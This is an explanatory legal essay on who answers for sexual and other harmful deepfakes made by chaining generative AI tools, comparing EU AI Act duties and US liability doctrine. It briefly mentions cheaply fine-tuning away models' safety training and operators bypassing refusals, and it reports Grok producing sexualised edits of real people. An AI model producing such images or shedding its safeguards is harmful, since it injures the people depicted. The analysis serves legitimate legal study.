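# Who answers for harmful media made with several generative AI tools: upstream provider, downstream tool, host and user

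## How media passes from one generative tool to another, and what a duty of care is

Generative AI tools make or alter pictures, video and sound on request. People often use more than one of them to make a fake picture of someone, and the companies behind the tools may have a contract with each other or may never have dealt with each other. When the result harms the person it shows, courts and legislators must decide who should have taken precautions and who pays. Most of the recent law on this question concerns sexual deepfakes. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that resembles a real person, object or event and would pass for authentic. A sexual deepfake shows a real person naked or in a sexual scene, usually without their consent.

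Nearly every case involves four kinds of actor. The upstream provider is the company that develops a generative model and licenses or releases it to others. A downstream tool is an app or service that builds on another company's model, or that alters media another model has made. The user is the person who asks for the media or publishes it. A host stores or spreads content or model files that other people supply, as a social network does with content and a public download site does with models.

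The supply chain extends beyond the model provider, the tool, the host and the user. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, sorted the technologies behind AI-made intimate images into eleven categories, including app stores, search engines and payment processors. They also point out that several US states have made it a crime to create such images without clearly defining who in the supply chain counts as the creator. The lack of a clear definition matters much more when two companies' models contributed to an image than when one person used one program.

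### An invented case

Company A licenses an image model and runs filters against sexual content. A user, C, uploads a photograph of a woman C knows and asks for a portrait with better light and a plain background. A's model returns an ordinary portrait. C then feeds the portrait into tool B, whose operator applies far fewer controls, and B turns it into a sexual image of the same woman. C posts the image on platform D, which stores it and shows it to other people.

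In an otherwise identical variant, B has no image model of its own and sends C's request over the internet to A's model, which makes the alteration. The woman's injury is the same, but A's position is very different.

### Three forms of chain

The original version is a case of successive use, in which a person feeds the finished output of one tool into another and the two companies have no link. B receives an ordinary image file. A cannot detect or stop the harmful alteration, because its last involvement was a harmless request for a portrait. A could have refused that request only by refusing to edit pictures of real people in general. It could also have added signed metadata or a hidden watermark that lets software recognise AI-made media, but such a mark does not prevent B's alteration and may not survive it. A's contribution is also easy to replace, since the photograph C started with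 would probably have worked nearly as well in B.

The variant is a case of embedded use, in which a downstream tool sends each request to a model running on the upstream provider's servers. It does this through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's program call another's. The source picture and the instruction both reach A's servers before any sexual image exists, so A can screen them and refuse. A can also inspect the finished image before sending it back, and can close B's account if B keeps sending bad requests. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, reviewed seven types of supply chain that researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies had identified, and judged that this one leaves the developer "a high level of control" through both technical and legal restrictions.

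That control has gaps, because B's operator may rewrite C's instruction before passing it on, and A will normally know B as its customer but know nothing about C. A also cannot tell from a picture whether the woman agreed to it, although a rule against all sexual images of real people would remove the need to know. Three Tennessee teenagers who are suing xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleged this sort of arrangement when they first sued. According to Fortune (2026), they described an app that had bought access to xAI's technology as "a cut-out or middleman".

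Other companies can also come between A and B. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a study of what suppliers owe the makers of high-risk AI systems under EU law, describes firms that reach a model through a cloud company hosting other developers' models. Such a firm has a contract with the cloud company and possibly none with the model's developer, and the cloud company may then be the one able to monitor and refuse requests. The study also describes AI agents, programs that carry out a task by calling outside services. The connection exists only while the agent runs, and the operator of the outside service may not know what kind of system is calling it. If C's agent picked an editing service, the service would receive the request, as in embedded use, but its operator would have no agreement with anyone about the request's purpose.

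The remaining form is the modified model. A publishes its model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, and B's operator downloads them, retrains them and runs the result. No request reaches A's servers, so A has nothing to refuse and no account to close. In its coverage of Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image models, WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material expands* reports that the maker of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, generally has no insight into what users ask of it. A also cannot take the model back. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), hosting sites can delete their copies, which puts off many casual users, but determined ones find copies elsewhere, and a developer cannot make anyone install a safer version.

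A has to do everything it can about a modified model before release. It can choose the training data, test what happens when someone strips out the safeguards, or decide against publishing the weights. The choice of data seems to matter a lot: the same report cites research in which removing harmful examples from the training data resisted malicious retraining ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may also weaken the model's useful abilities. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) finds that upstream developers like A are unlikely to predict the risks of every modification, and that the people who modify a model may lack the information about it they need to identify the risks of the modified version.

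Some companies let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) while it stays on the company's servers. If A did this, it could still screen requests after the retraining, as it can in embedded use. A can no longer see requests once the model moves to a machine that A does not run.

Nobody has a general count of how common each form is, but Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) give a partial one in *From Celebrities to Anyone*. They collected sexual deepfakes from one anonymous forum over 41 days in early 2026 and used a commercial detector to identify the most likely source model for each. The detector attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, Alibaba's video model. Both are open-weight, and the researchers conclude that no single body can prevent or monitor misuse of such models after release. These shares are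 the detector's estimates, and a forum where skilled members make images for others may differ greatly from the market for paid apps. Still, much of the material on that forum came from models whose developers could not block it when it was generated.

The forms can also combine. In the invented case, B might run on a retrained copy of a third company's open model. There would then be two upstream providers, A for the portrait and the third company for the weights, and neither could have seen the sexual image when B produced it.

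### What a negligence claim requires

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm to others. In English and American law, a person harmed because somebody neglected this duty can sue in negligence, and has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. French and German law arrange these elements differently but also include fault, causation and loss. The woman would need a negligence claim mostly against the companies, because C acted on purpose and in many places she can sue C for an intentional wrong such as a violation of privacy.

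The woman must first show that A owed her a duty of care, which is difficult because she was never A's customer and the person who hurt her did so deliberately. Common-law courts hesitate to make one party guard against another's deliberate wrongdoing, though they are more willing to do so if the defendant had some control over the wrongdoer or created the danger. Her lawyers would have a much stronger argument about control in a case of embedded use than in one of successive use.

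Breach means that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand put the test as an inequality: a defendant is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose that a check on uploaded faces costs a company €100,000 a year, and that without it the company's service would produce ten abusive images a year, each doing €50,000 of harm. The expected loss is €500,000, so leaving out the check is a breach. Now suppose that the company sits at the portrait end of a successive chain, and that its check would stop only one abusive image in a hundred because users can turn to any other photograph. The check then prevents only €5,000 of expected harm a year, so leaving it out is not a breach. Courts rarely have such figures,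 but the example shows why breach depends so much on what a company could see and stop, because a precaution counts only for the harm it would have prevented.

To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness, and that the link between the two is close enough for the law to recognise. A later deliberate act by someone else can defeat the second part. In the variant, the image that injured the woman came from A's servers, but A can still argue that C would have found another app within minutes and that C's decision to publish did the damage. A's argument is stronger in the original version, because the portrait hardly mattered.

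Damage means a loss that the law compensates. A lost job or a therapy bill usually qualifies, but in negligence distress alone often does not. This is a problem for people harmed by such media, because distress may be their main injury.

### Strict liability, safe harbours and fines

Under strict liability the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The usual example is a defective product, where the maker pays for the injury however careful it was. The woman would argue that A's model, or B's app, was defective because it would make sexual images of real people on request. She would still have to prove the defect, the causal link and the damage. In American cases over a product's design, courts often ask whether a reasonable safer design was available, so the parties still argue about precautions, much as they would if she had to prove carelessness.

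A safe harbour blocks a legal claim that might otherwise succeed. It frees a service from liability for other people's content if the service meets set conditions, typically that it did not know of the unlawful item and removed it promptly after learning of it. D is the obvious candidate for one. This protection would not be a finding that D behaved well, and the woman could still sue everyone else. Lawyers disagree about whether A or B could use a safe harbour, since their models produced the picture.

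A regulator's fine is separate from damages. A public authority imposes it for breaking a public rule, often without having to show that anybody suffered, and the money does not go to the victim. Damages compensate one person, who has to bring the claim and prove it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative systems to mark their output in machine-readable form and deployers to label deepfakes visibly. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and national authorities do most of the enforcing. B's operator might pay such a fine over a missing mark, and the woman would receive none of it. Even if A marked the portrait perfectly and owed no fine, it might still face her claim. In some countries, though, courts treat the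 breach of a protective rule as evidence of negligence or as a ground for damages in itself.

Who owes the duties in the AI Act depends on two terms defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. By these definitions, A is a provider, and so is B's operator, even in the variant where the model inside B belongs to A. If A had published only a model's weights, it would still be the provider of a model, but Article 50 applies to systems, and the Commission only encourages makers of models alone to build in marking.

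C and D probably have no duty under Article 50. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media as outside the Act, unless they regularly earn money from it, which makes them a deployer. Other law still applies to them. A platform that only distributes what others made is not a deployer, but the Commission strongly encourages it to preserve marks and labels. The guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means. As the guidelines stand, the Act's transparency duties in this case fall on the two companies that made the tools, not on the person who published the image or the platform that showed it to the public.

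### Five answers

Lawmakers, courts and scholars have proposed five main ways to place the duty of care. The first holds the user responsible, as the person who chose the victim and decided to publish. The second places the duty on whoever modifies a model or system and offers the result under their own name. The third requires the upstream provider to build in protection against misuse it can foresee, including misuse through other companies' tools. The fourth places the duty on the host, which can take the media down and limit how far it spreads. The fifth is shared liability, under which everyone whose fault contributed is liable to the victim, and they divide the cost among themselves afterwards. In its strongest version, joint and several liability, each of them is liable for the whole loss.

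## The case for holding the user responsible

In the invented case, C chose the woman, uploaded her photograph, told B what to do with it and posted the result. Nobody at A or B knew who she was or wished her harm. People who would hold C alone responsible start from these facts. They regard an image or voice generator as a general tool, like a camera or a word processor, and think that anyone who uses such a tool cruelly should answer for the cruelty.

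Often the user is also the only one who knows what makes a piece of media wrongful. A request to have a cloned voice read a paragraph aloud may come from a patient who is losing the ability to speak, or from a fraudster about to phone the speaker's parents. The two requests can look identical to the company because they differ in whether the speaker agreed and what the user plans to do with the recording. This argument is weaker for sexual images, since a company could refuse to make any of real people and few users would lose a lawful use that mattered to them. It is strongest for voice cloning, satire and ordinary photo editing, where no such simple rule exists.

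Another argument for holding users responsible is that making companies liable for their customers' conduct would restrict free expression. Suppose a company earns €0.05 for each altered picture of a politician, and one in 100,000 leads to a claim for €50,000. Its expected liability is €0.50 a picture, ten times what it earns, so it will refuse all such pictures, including harmless satire. A user such as C pays only for C's own picture and has no reason to give up a harmless one.

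That sum assumes the company pays whenever harm follows. A judge applying Learned Hand's test would count the lost satire as part of the burden of refusing, and would often conclude that the company was right to allow the pictures. A company unsure how a judge would rule might still refuse too many requests. Even so, the fear of over-blocking is a good argument against strict liability but a much weaker one against a duty of reasonable care.

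### Musk's position in January 2026

In early 2026, Elon Musk publicly placed responsibility on users after people had used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and girls in photographs on X, the social network in the same group of companies. He wrote that anyone making illegal content with Grok "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", according to the legal site Lawfare. X's safety account repeated the warning on 3 January. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that the account promised to remove illegal material, suspend accounts permanently and work with the police, but did not announce any change to Grok. X's new terms of service, in force from 15 January, also make users responsible for the AI content they create, according to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026).

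The comparison with uploading is the weak point in Musk's position, because X only stores and shows the pictures that users upload, whereas Grok produced these pictures.

Governments did not accept the argument either. Gulf News' *Musk says users, not Grok, are liable* reports that India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to explain what it had done, and that French officials referred cases to prosecutors. On the day the new terms took effect, X announced that Grok would no longer generate images of real people in a state of undress where that is illegal, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026). The restriction suggests that users were not the only ones who could have acted, though it does not prove that X had a legal duty to act sooner.

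### Answering for someone else's wrong in American law

The best legal support for holding the user responsible comes from American rules on secondary liability, which is liability for another person's wrong. Four Supreme Court cases set out most of the doctrine. Three concern copyright and one concerns terrorism, so none binds a state court hearing a deepfake victim's claim. AI companies still have good reason to cite them, because they show how reluctant American judges are to hold suppliers liable for what their customers do.

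The earliest decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Film studios sued Sony because owners of its Betamax video recorder were copying television programmes. They argued that Sony was liable because it sold the machines knowing that some buyers might infringe copyright. The Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. The majority borrowed a rule from patent law that protects sellers of ordinary goods, and held that Sony was not liable if the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax met this test because most owners used it to record a programme and watch it once later, which the Court considered fair use, and many broadcasters did not object.

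A portrait editor like A's would easily pass this test, as would a B that edited all sorts of pictures. But the majority also relied on Sony having contact with its customers only at the moment of sale. It distinguished earlier cases in which the supplier had a continuing relationship with the infringer and could control what happened. A company that publishes a model's weights is in roughly Sony's position, unlike one that answers every request on its own servers.

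The file-sharing companies Grokster and StreamCast tried to rely on the Betamax ruling two decades later. Their software could exchange any kind of file, though a statistician hired by the film studios found that nearly 90% of the files available on one of the networks were copyrighted. In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer v. Grokster* (2005) the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a product's lawful uses do not protect a distributor who promotes it for infringement, as shown by clear statements or other active steps. The Court found three signs of intent to promote infringement. Both companies had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright owners had sued. Neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both sold advertising, so they earned more as people copied more.

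Under this standard, an operator of B that advertised its app as a way to undress a classmate would face a serious risk of liability. Poor filters alone would not make it liable, because the Court cautioned that a failure to prevent infringement cannot prove intent without other evidence. A could be liable only if it had done something similar itself, such as pitching its model to the makers of undressing apps.

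The terrorism case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for aiding and abetting, because the companies knew that the terrorist group ISIS used their services and did too little to remove it. Under the test that the Court used, the claimant must show that:

- the person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury;
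- the defendant was generally aware of its own part in unlawful activity;
- the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

The family failed on the last point. Judges weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a claimant with little evidence of one needs strong evidence of the other, and the Court looked for conscious, culpable participation in the attack itself. The companies had offered ISIS the same service as everyone else, and the complaint was mostly about their failure to act. The family also could not identify any duty to cut off customers who misuse a communications service.

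A is safe under *Taamneh* in the original version of the invented case, since it neither knew about the sexual image nor helped to make it. B's position is weaker because Twitter let people upload material without looking at it first, while B receives an instruction to undress a particular woman and carries it out. B's operator would probably reply that no employee read the instruction. The Court did not need to decide whether a company knows about a request that only its software has processed, and much of the case against B would depend on the answer.

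### *Cox v. Sony* and its limits

Cox Communications supplies internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices, each linked to a connection used to share copyrighted work. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement in that period and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

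On 25 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cox. The majority held that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A claimant can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, as in *Grokster*, or tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough.

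If state courts applied this test to deepfakes, A would not be liable in either version of the invented case, even if the woman had repeatedly written to it about B. B would be liable if it promoted itself for undressing people or could do little else. A general photo editor with careless filters would not be liable.

Seven justices joined that opinion. Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as another route to liability. They would let a court infer intent from near-certain knowledge, as when someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it. They reasoned that Cox lacked such knowledge because a notice identified a connection, not a person, and some of Cox's customers were regional providers who resold access to thousands of households. That chain looks much like embedded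 use, with A in Cox's place and B as the reseller, except that A receives the photograph and the instruction before the image exists, while Cox heard about an infringement only afterwards.

Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, objects that the majority ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony sold a recorder and never dealt with the buyer again, so it could not know which buyers would infringe. A service provider may not know at first either, but it can learn that a particular customer is breaking the law and must then decide whether to keep serving them. Ochoa argues that the real issue in *Cox* was whether the company had to end the relationship at that point. The same objection applies to a company that keeps answering B's requests after learning what B does with the results.

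All four cases assume that somebody other than the defendant committed the wrong, which a deepfake victim can dispute. Cox carried traffic and Sony sold a machine. In the Betamax case, the Court distinguished a 1911 ruling against the maker of an unauthorised film of *Ben Hur* because the film-maker had supplied the work itself and not just the means of copying. An image generator also supplies the finished picture, so the woman could argue that the company whose model made the image committed a wrong of its own. She could also sue the company for its own carelessness or for a defective product, without having to prove that it shared C's purpose. The Supreme Court's cases therefore give A and B a strong defence against liability for C's wrong, but they do not decide whether A or B did anything wrong itself.

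### The criminal offence and the first convictions

Congress made C's conduct a federal crime in May 2025. The Take It Down Act prohibits knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery" that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that she had not willingly exposed what the picture shows, either publicly or commercially, that the picture is not a matter of public concern, and that the defendant intended or caused harm. The maximum prison sentence for publication is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images on request.

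C commits this offence by posting the image. Making it and keeping it private is not enough, and neither A nor B posts anything. Grok is a harder case because Grok itself posted many of its edited pictures on X, in public replies to the users who asked for them.

James Strahler of Ohio was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. According to Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026), he sent harassing messages with real and AI-generated nude images to numerous women, and pleaded guilty in April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Most of that sentence presumably reflects the first two offences, because the Act's maximum terms are short.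 The government has also used the Act against a website, with officials crediting it in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries*, which announced the seizure of CFAKE.com.

Strahler's methods give some support to holding the user responsible. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that he used dozens of AI platforms and over 100 web-based models to make more than 700 illicit images. A refusal by any one of those companies would have changed very little, and Strahler was the only participant involved in all the images. But the same facts show how many tools would make such images for anyone who asked, so holding one user responsible may not protect the next victim.

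### The fake Biden call

The user also bore most of the penalties in the best-known American case of voice cloning. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording from Paul Carpenter, a magician, who made it with ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software.

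The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, fined Kramer $6 million over the calls, which displayed a false caller number. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put them on the network, paid $1 million to settle the FCC's case against it. ElevenLabs suspended the account behind the recording and paid no penalty. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

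The case gives less support than it first appears to for blaming the user and leaving the toolmaker alone. Lingo did not imitate anybody's voice, but the FCC pursued it for breaking a rule that carriers must take steps to verify the callers whose numbers they vouch for. No comparable federal rule required a voice-cloning company to check whose voice a customer was copying. Lingo and ElevenLabs were treated differently because of the rules that existed in 2024, which is not evidence that ElevenLabs had taken enough care.

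### Users who are anonymous or have no money

A rule that makes only the user liable does little for a victim who cannot find the user, or whose user cannot pay damages. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky build their argument in *Deepfake Liability* (*North Carolina Law Review*, 2026) on this problem. They say the people who make sexual deepfakes are extremely hard to identify, and that identifying them usually doesn't help because most are "judgment proof", meaning they have too little money to pay a court award. Suing the platforms that spread the images does not work either, in their view, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the main American safe harbour for online services, protects them.

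One article proposes suing the developers of generative AI tools for defective design, under ordinary product liability law, because the tools lack effective safeguards. The developers can afford to pay damages, and the article argues that Section 230 does not protect them. The threat of damages would also push them to build in basic safety measures, which the article expects to reduce political deepfakes too.

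Someone who favours user responsibility can answer that a company's wealth is no reason to blame it for another person's cruelty. That is a fair reply to the point about money, but it does not address the point about safeguards. A defective-design claim rests on the developer's own failure to take a precaution, so it does not depend on treating the developer as C's accomplice, and *Cox* and *Taamneh* would be much less of an obstacle.

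A different weakness of the remedy is that it works unevenly across the three forms of chain. In embedded use, the developer can filter requests, so a safer design exists. In successive use, A's portrait editor has no obvious defect, and the woman would have to sue B. If B is a retrained copy of an open model, and its operator hides behind a shell company, that operator may be as hard to find and as short of money as C. She would then have the much harder task of showing that the original developer should have released a different model or none at all. *Deepfake Liability* best solves the problem of the untraceable user when a solvent company's model made the image.

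### The AI Act and private users

European law goes further than American law in regulating the media itself, but the AI Act's duties do not reach most people in C's position. Article 2(10) exempts users engaged in "a purely personal, non-professional activity", and the European Commission extends this exemption even to deepfakes on social media. The Commission requires the activity to be both personal and non-professional, so a person who is working for a business is not exempt. The exemption covers only the user, so if someone makes a deepfake for a family Christmas card, the company that provides the tool must still mark the picture in machine-readable form.

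It is strange to call a public post purely personal. EU data protection law has an exemption similar to the AI Act's, for purely personal or household activity, but in *Lindqvist* (2003) the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply it to a Swedish churchgoer who had put details about her fellow parish volunteers on a public web page. The Court could read the AI Act in the same way.

How much the exemption hurts victims depends on the kind of media. It frees C from having to label the deepfake as artificial. A label would do little for the woman in the invented case, who is harmed mainly by people seeing the image rather than by their believing it. A false recording of a candidate or a relative harms by deceiving people, so the missing label matters a good deal there.

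The Commission replies that the exemption does not affect other European or national law, and for sexual deepfakes this is mostly sound. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, creating or altering sexual images of a person and publishing them without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. It makes no exception for private individuals. English law now also criminalises creating such an image of an adult, or asking someone else to create it, even if nobody publishes it. If C posts on a public page, the woman may also be able to claim compensation under data protection law.

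But prosecutors and claimants still have to find the user. The experts Michigan Public consulted consider such prosecutions increasingly difficult. Strahler was probably easier to trace than most because he did not hide from the people around his victims. A&E reports that he sent videos to one woman's boss and co-workers. A member of an anonymous forum who makes images for strangers leaves far fewer traces. Even a successful prosecution pays the victim only if the offender has money for the court to take.

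## The case for passing responsibility to whoever modifies the system

In the invented case, C may be impossible to find, but B's operator is a business whose product turned an ordinary picture into a sexual image. A's portrait editor did not do this. On one view, responsibility follows control, so whoever changes an AI system or gives it a new purpose takes over the duties for the changed version, and the company that made the original answers only for the original.

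Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, bases the idea on product safety law, which gives manufacturers the main duties because they control the design. The person who makes a change also tends to know the most about it. If B's operator retrained a model, it chose the training pictures, knows what customers ask for and can test the result before selling it. The original developer would have to anticipate every change anyone might make. Williams and colleagues noted in 2025 that the public site Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be altered versions of older ones.

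The rule would also protect useful changes. Upstream developers rarely have the staff or specialist knowledge to adapt a model for hospitals or banks, so other firms do it. If developers were liable for whatever those firms did, they would be safest forbidding changes.

Control can also be a reason to hold the developer responsible. According to Teichmann, the AI Act sets lighter duties for openly released models because their developers no longer control what happens to them. But only the developer could decide to give up that control, and someone who blames the developer can argue that it had full control before release and chose to publish anyway.

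### The three triggers in Article 25

Article 25 of the AI Act is the clearest legal statement of the rule. It covers high-risk systems, meaning AI used in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or for listed purposes in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The provider of such a system has the Act's heaviest duties. It must manage risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone else in the chain takes over these duties by doing one of three things.

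In the simplest case, a company that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider, although it can agree with the original provider to divide the duties differently. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that this company should answer for the product because buyers trust the name they see.

A company also becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that stays high-risk. Under the Act, a modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the assessed purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys software for ranking job applicants, then feeds it staff appraisals and attendance records to choose employees for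 promotion, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes probably make the retailer the provider. If it had only lowered the cut-off score on the vendor's settings page, its status would be much less clear.

The remaining trigger is a change of purpose that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, even if nobody modifies the software. A firm that builds a recruiting tool by sending CVs to a general chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because recruitment is listed as a high-risk use. Scholars disagree about more casual use. Hacker and Holweg think a company becomes a provider as soon as its personnel department uses ChatGPT to assess a few candidates, even if a person checks the result. Schnurr finds it unclear whether using a chatbot to summarise and compare CVs is enough, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers.

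### What the original provider still owes

Under Article 25(2), once one of the triggers applies, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that specific system, but it must still cooperate closely with the new provider. Amendments made in July 2026 specify that this cooperation includes, where relevant, technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing and validation. This helps make up for the modifier's lack of information about the original model.

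The original provider can avoid the duty to cooperate and hand over documentation by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Read literally, this exception stops the whole paragraph from applying, including the sentence that releases the original provider. But the exception goes on to mention only that duty, and Schnurr takes it to lift nothing else. On this reading, a company that changed the system against the original provider's wishes would take on every high-risk duty and have no right to the original provider's help.

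Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or service that forms part of it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. People who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, such as an image-resizing library, are exempt. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, so the developer of an open-source language model still needs an agreement.

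This duty is hard to apply to long chains because a supplier may not know where its product ends up. Schnurr would impose it only on suppliers that have a contract with the provider about that particular system. Each of those suppliers would get what it needed from its own suppliers. Schnurr would also let a supplier rule out high-risk use in its terms, unless its marketing or other conduct showed that it had accepted such use.

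### Why image tools usually fall outside Article 25

The Act's high-risk list does not include apps that undress people in photographs, portrait editors or general voice cloners. A separate ban in the Act covers undressing apps and has its own test of "significant technical modification". However, the list does include systems intended to influence the outcome of an election, so a company that took a general voice cloner and sold it for calls like the fake Biden one could become a high-risk provider by changing the system's purpose.

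The July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those dates, a modifier has no such duties to take over.

Article 25 would also not cover the original version of the invented case, for the more basic reason that nobody modified a system. B altered A's picture but not A's editor. Schnurr describes the same difficulty in a hospital, where a program that scores patients' surgical risk passes its scores to another company's program that watches for deterioration after the operation. An update to the scoring program can make the monitoring program less reliable, though nobody has changed that program and the update may not count as a substantial modification. The danger comes from using the two programs together. The principle behind Article 25 still supports holding B's operator responsible,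 because the operator controls B, but a rule about modifying systems adds nothing to that.

For generative media, the closest equivalent is an example in the European Commission's transparency guidelines. In it, a company modifies another provider's generative system, perhaps with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. That company becomes the provider of the new system, and the original provider remains responsible only for the original one. Each must therefore make sure that its own version marks its output as AI-made.

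An open-source licence does not exempt the provider of a complete system from the transparency duties. Those duties do not cover weights published on their own, so an operator that built B on downloaded weights would be the only party required to mark the app's output.

### When retraining a model makes someone its provider

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Article 25 does not settle who the provider is after another party retrains such a model. The Commission tried to fill this gap in its July 2025 guidelines. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification used a third of the computation that went into the original.

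Very few modifiers will reach that level. Suppose that training the original model took 10^24 arithmetic operations, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 × 10^23. A good graphics card performs perhaps 10^14 operations a second, or 8.6 × 10^18 a day, so someone retraining the model at home on one card would need over a century to reach the threshold. Harmful changes need far less computation. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically cost under 1% of the original training, and other research that cheaply removed models' safety training while largely preserving their abilities.

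Hacker and Holweg, who analysed a draft of the guidelines with the same one-third rule, object that computing power is a poor guide to danger, because a small amount of retraining can change a model's behaviour sharply and unexpectedly. They would keep the threshold but add what they call consequence scanning, a short structured review of what could go wrong. If the review found a major new risk, the modifier would become the provider however little computation it had used. Changing a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests would usually be enough. An operator who retrained an open image model to undress people would fall far below the Commission's threshold but would probably become the provider under their proposal.

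The woman in the invented case might not gain much from this. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* says that such a modifier's duties cover only the modification, for example adding details of the new data to the original provider's documentation. B's operator could complete that paperwork and go on selling sexual images. The retrained model also may not count as general-purpose. The draft guidelines gave a model that only enlarges images as an example of one that is too narrow, and a model that only undresses people could be too narrow for the same reason.

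Article 53 also requires the upstream provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that want to build it into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. The Act relaxes some of the documentation duties for open models. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, though models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

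In the variant, where B's app runs on A's model, A owes B this information if the model is general-purpose. A owes B none in the original version, because B never built A's model into anything. Even in the variant, the information would have done little to help the woman. It helps a careful firm that might misjudge what a model can do, but the operator of an undressing app already knows what the model can do.

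### Components and altered products in American law

American courts have long had to decide who answers for a product with parts from several companies. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out the component-parts rule in its 1998 restatement of product liability law. Under this rule, a company is not liable for a dangerous product merely because it supplied a part. It is liable if the part itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it was substantially involved in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

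In the variant, A's model is a component of B's app. The woman could again argue that the model itself was defective, or that A's engineers had helped to design the app. Her case would be much weaker if A's model normally refused to undress real people and B's operator had secretly bypassed the refusals. A company that only publishes weights usually doesn't help design apps, so she would have to show that the weights themselves were defective. The rule barely applies to the original version, in which A gave a picture to C and supplied no part of B.

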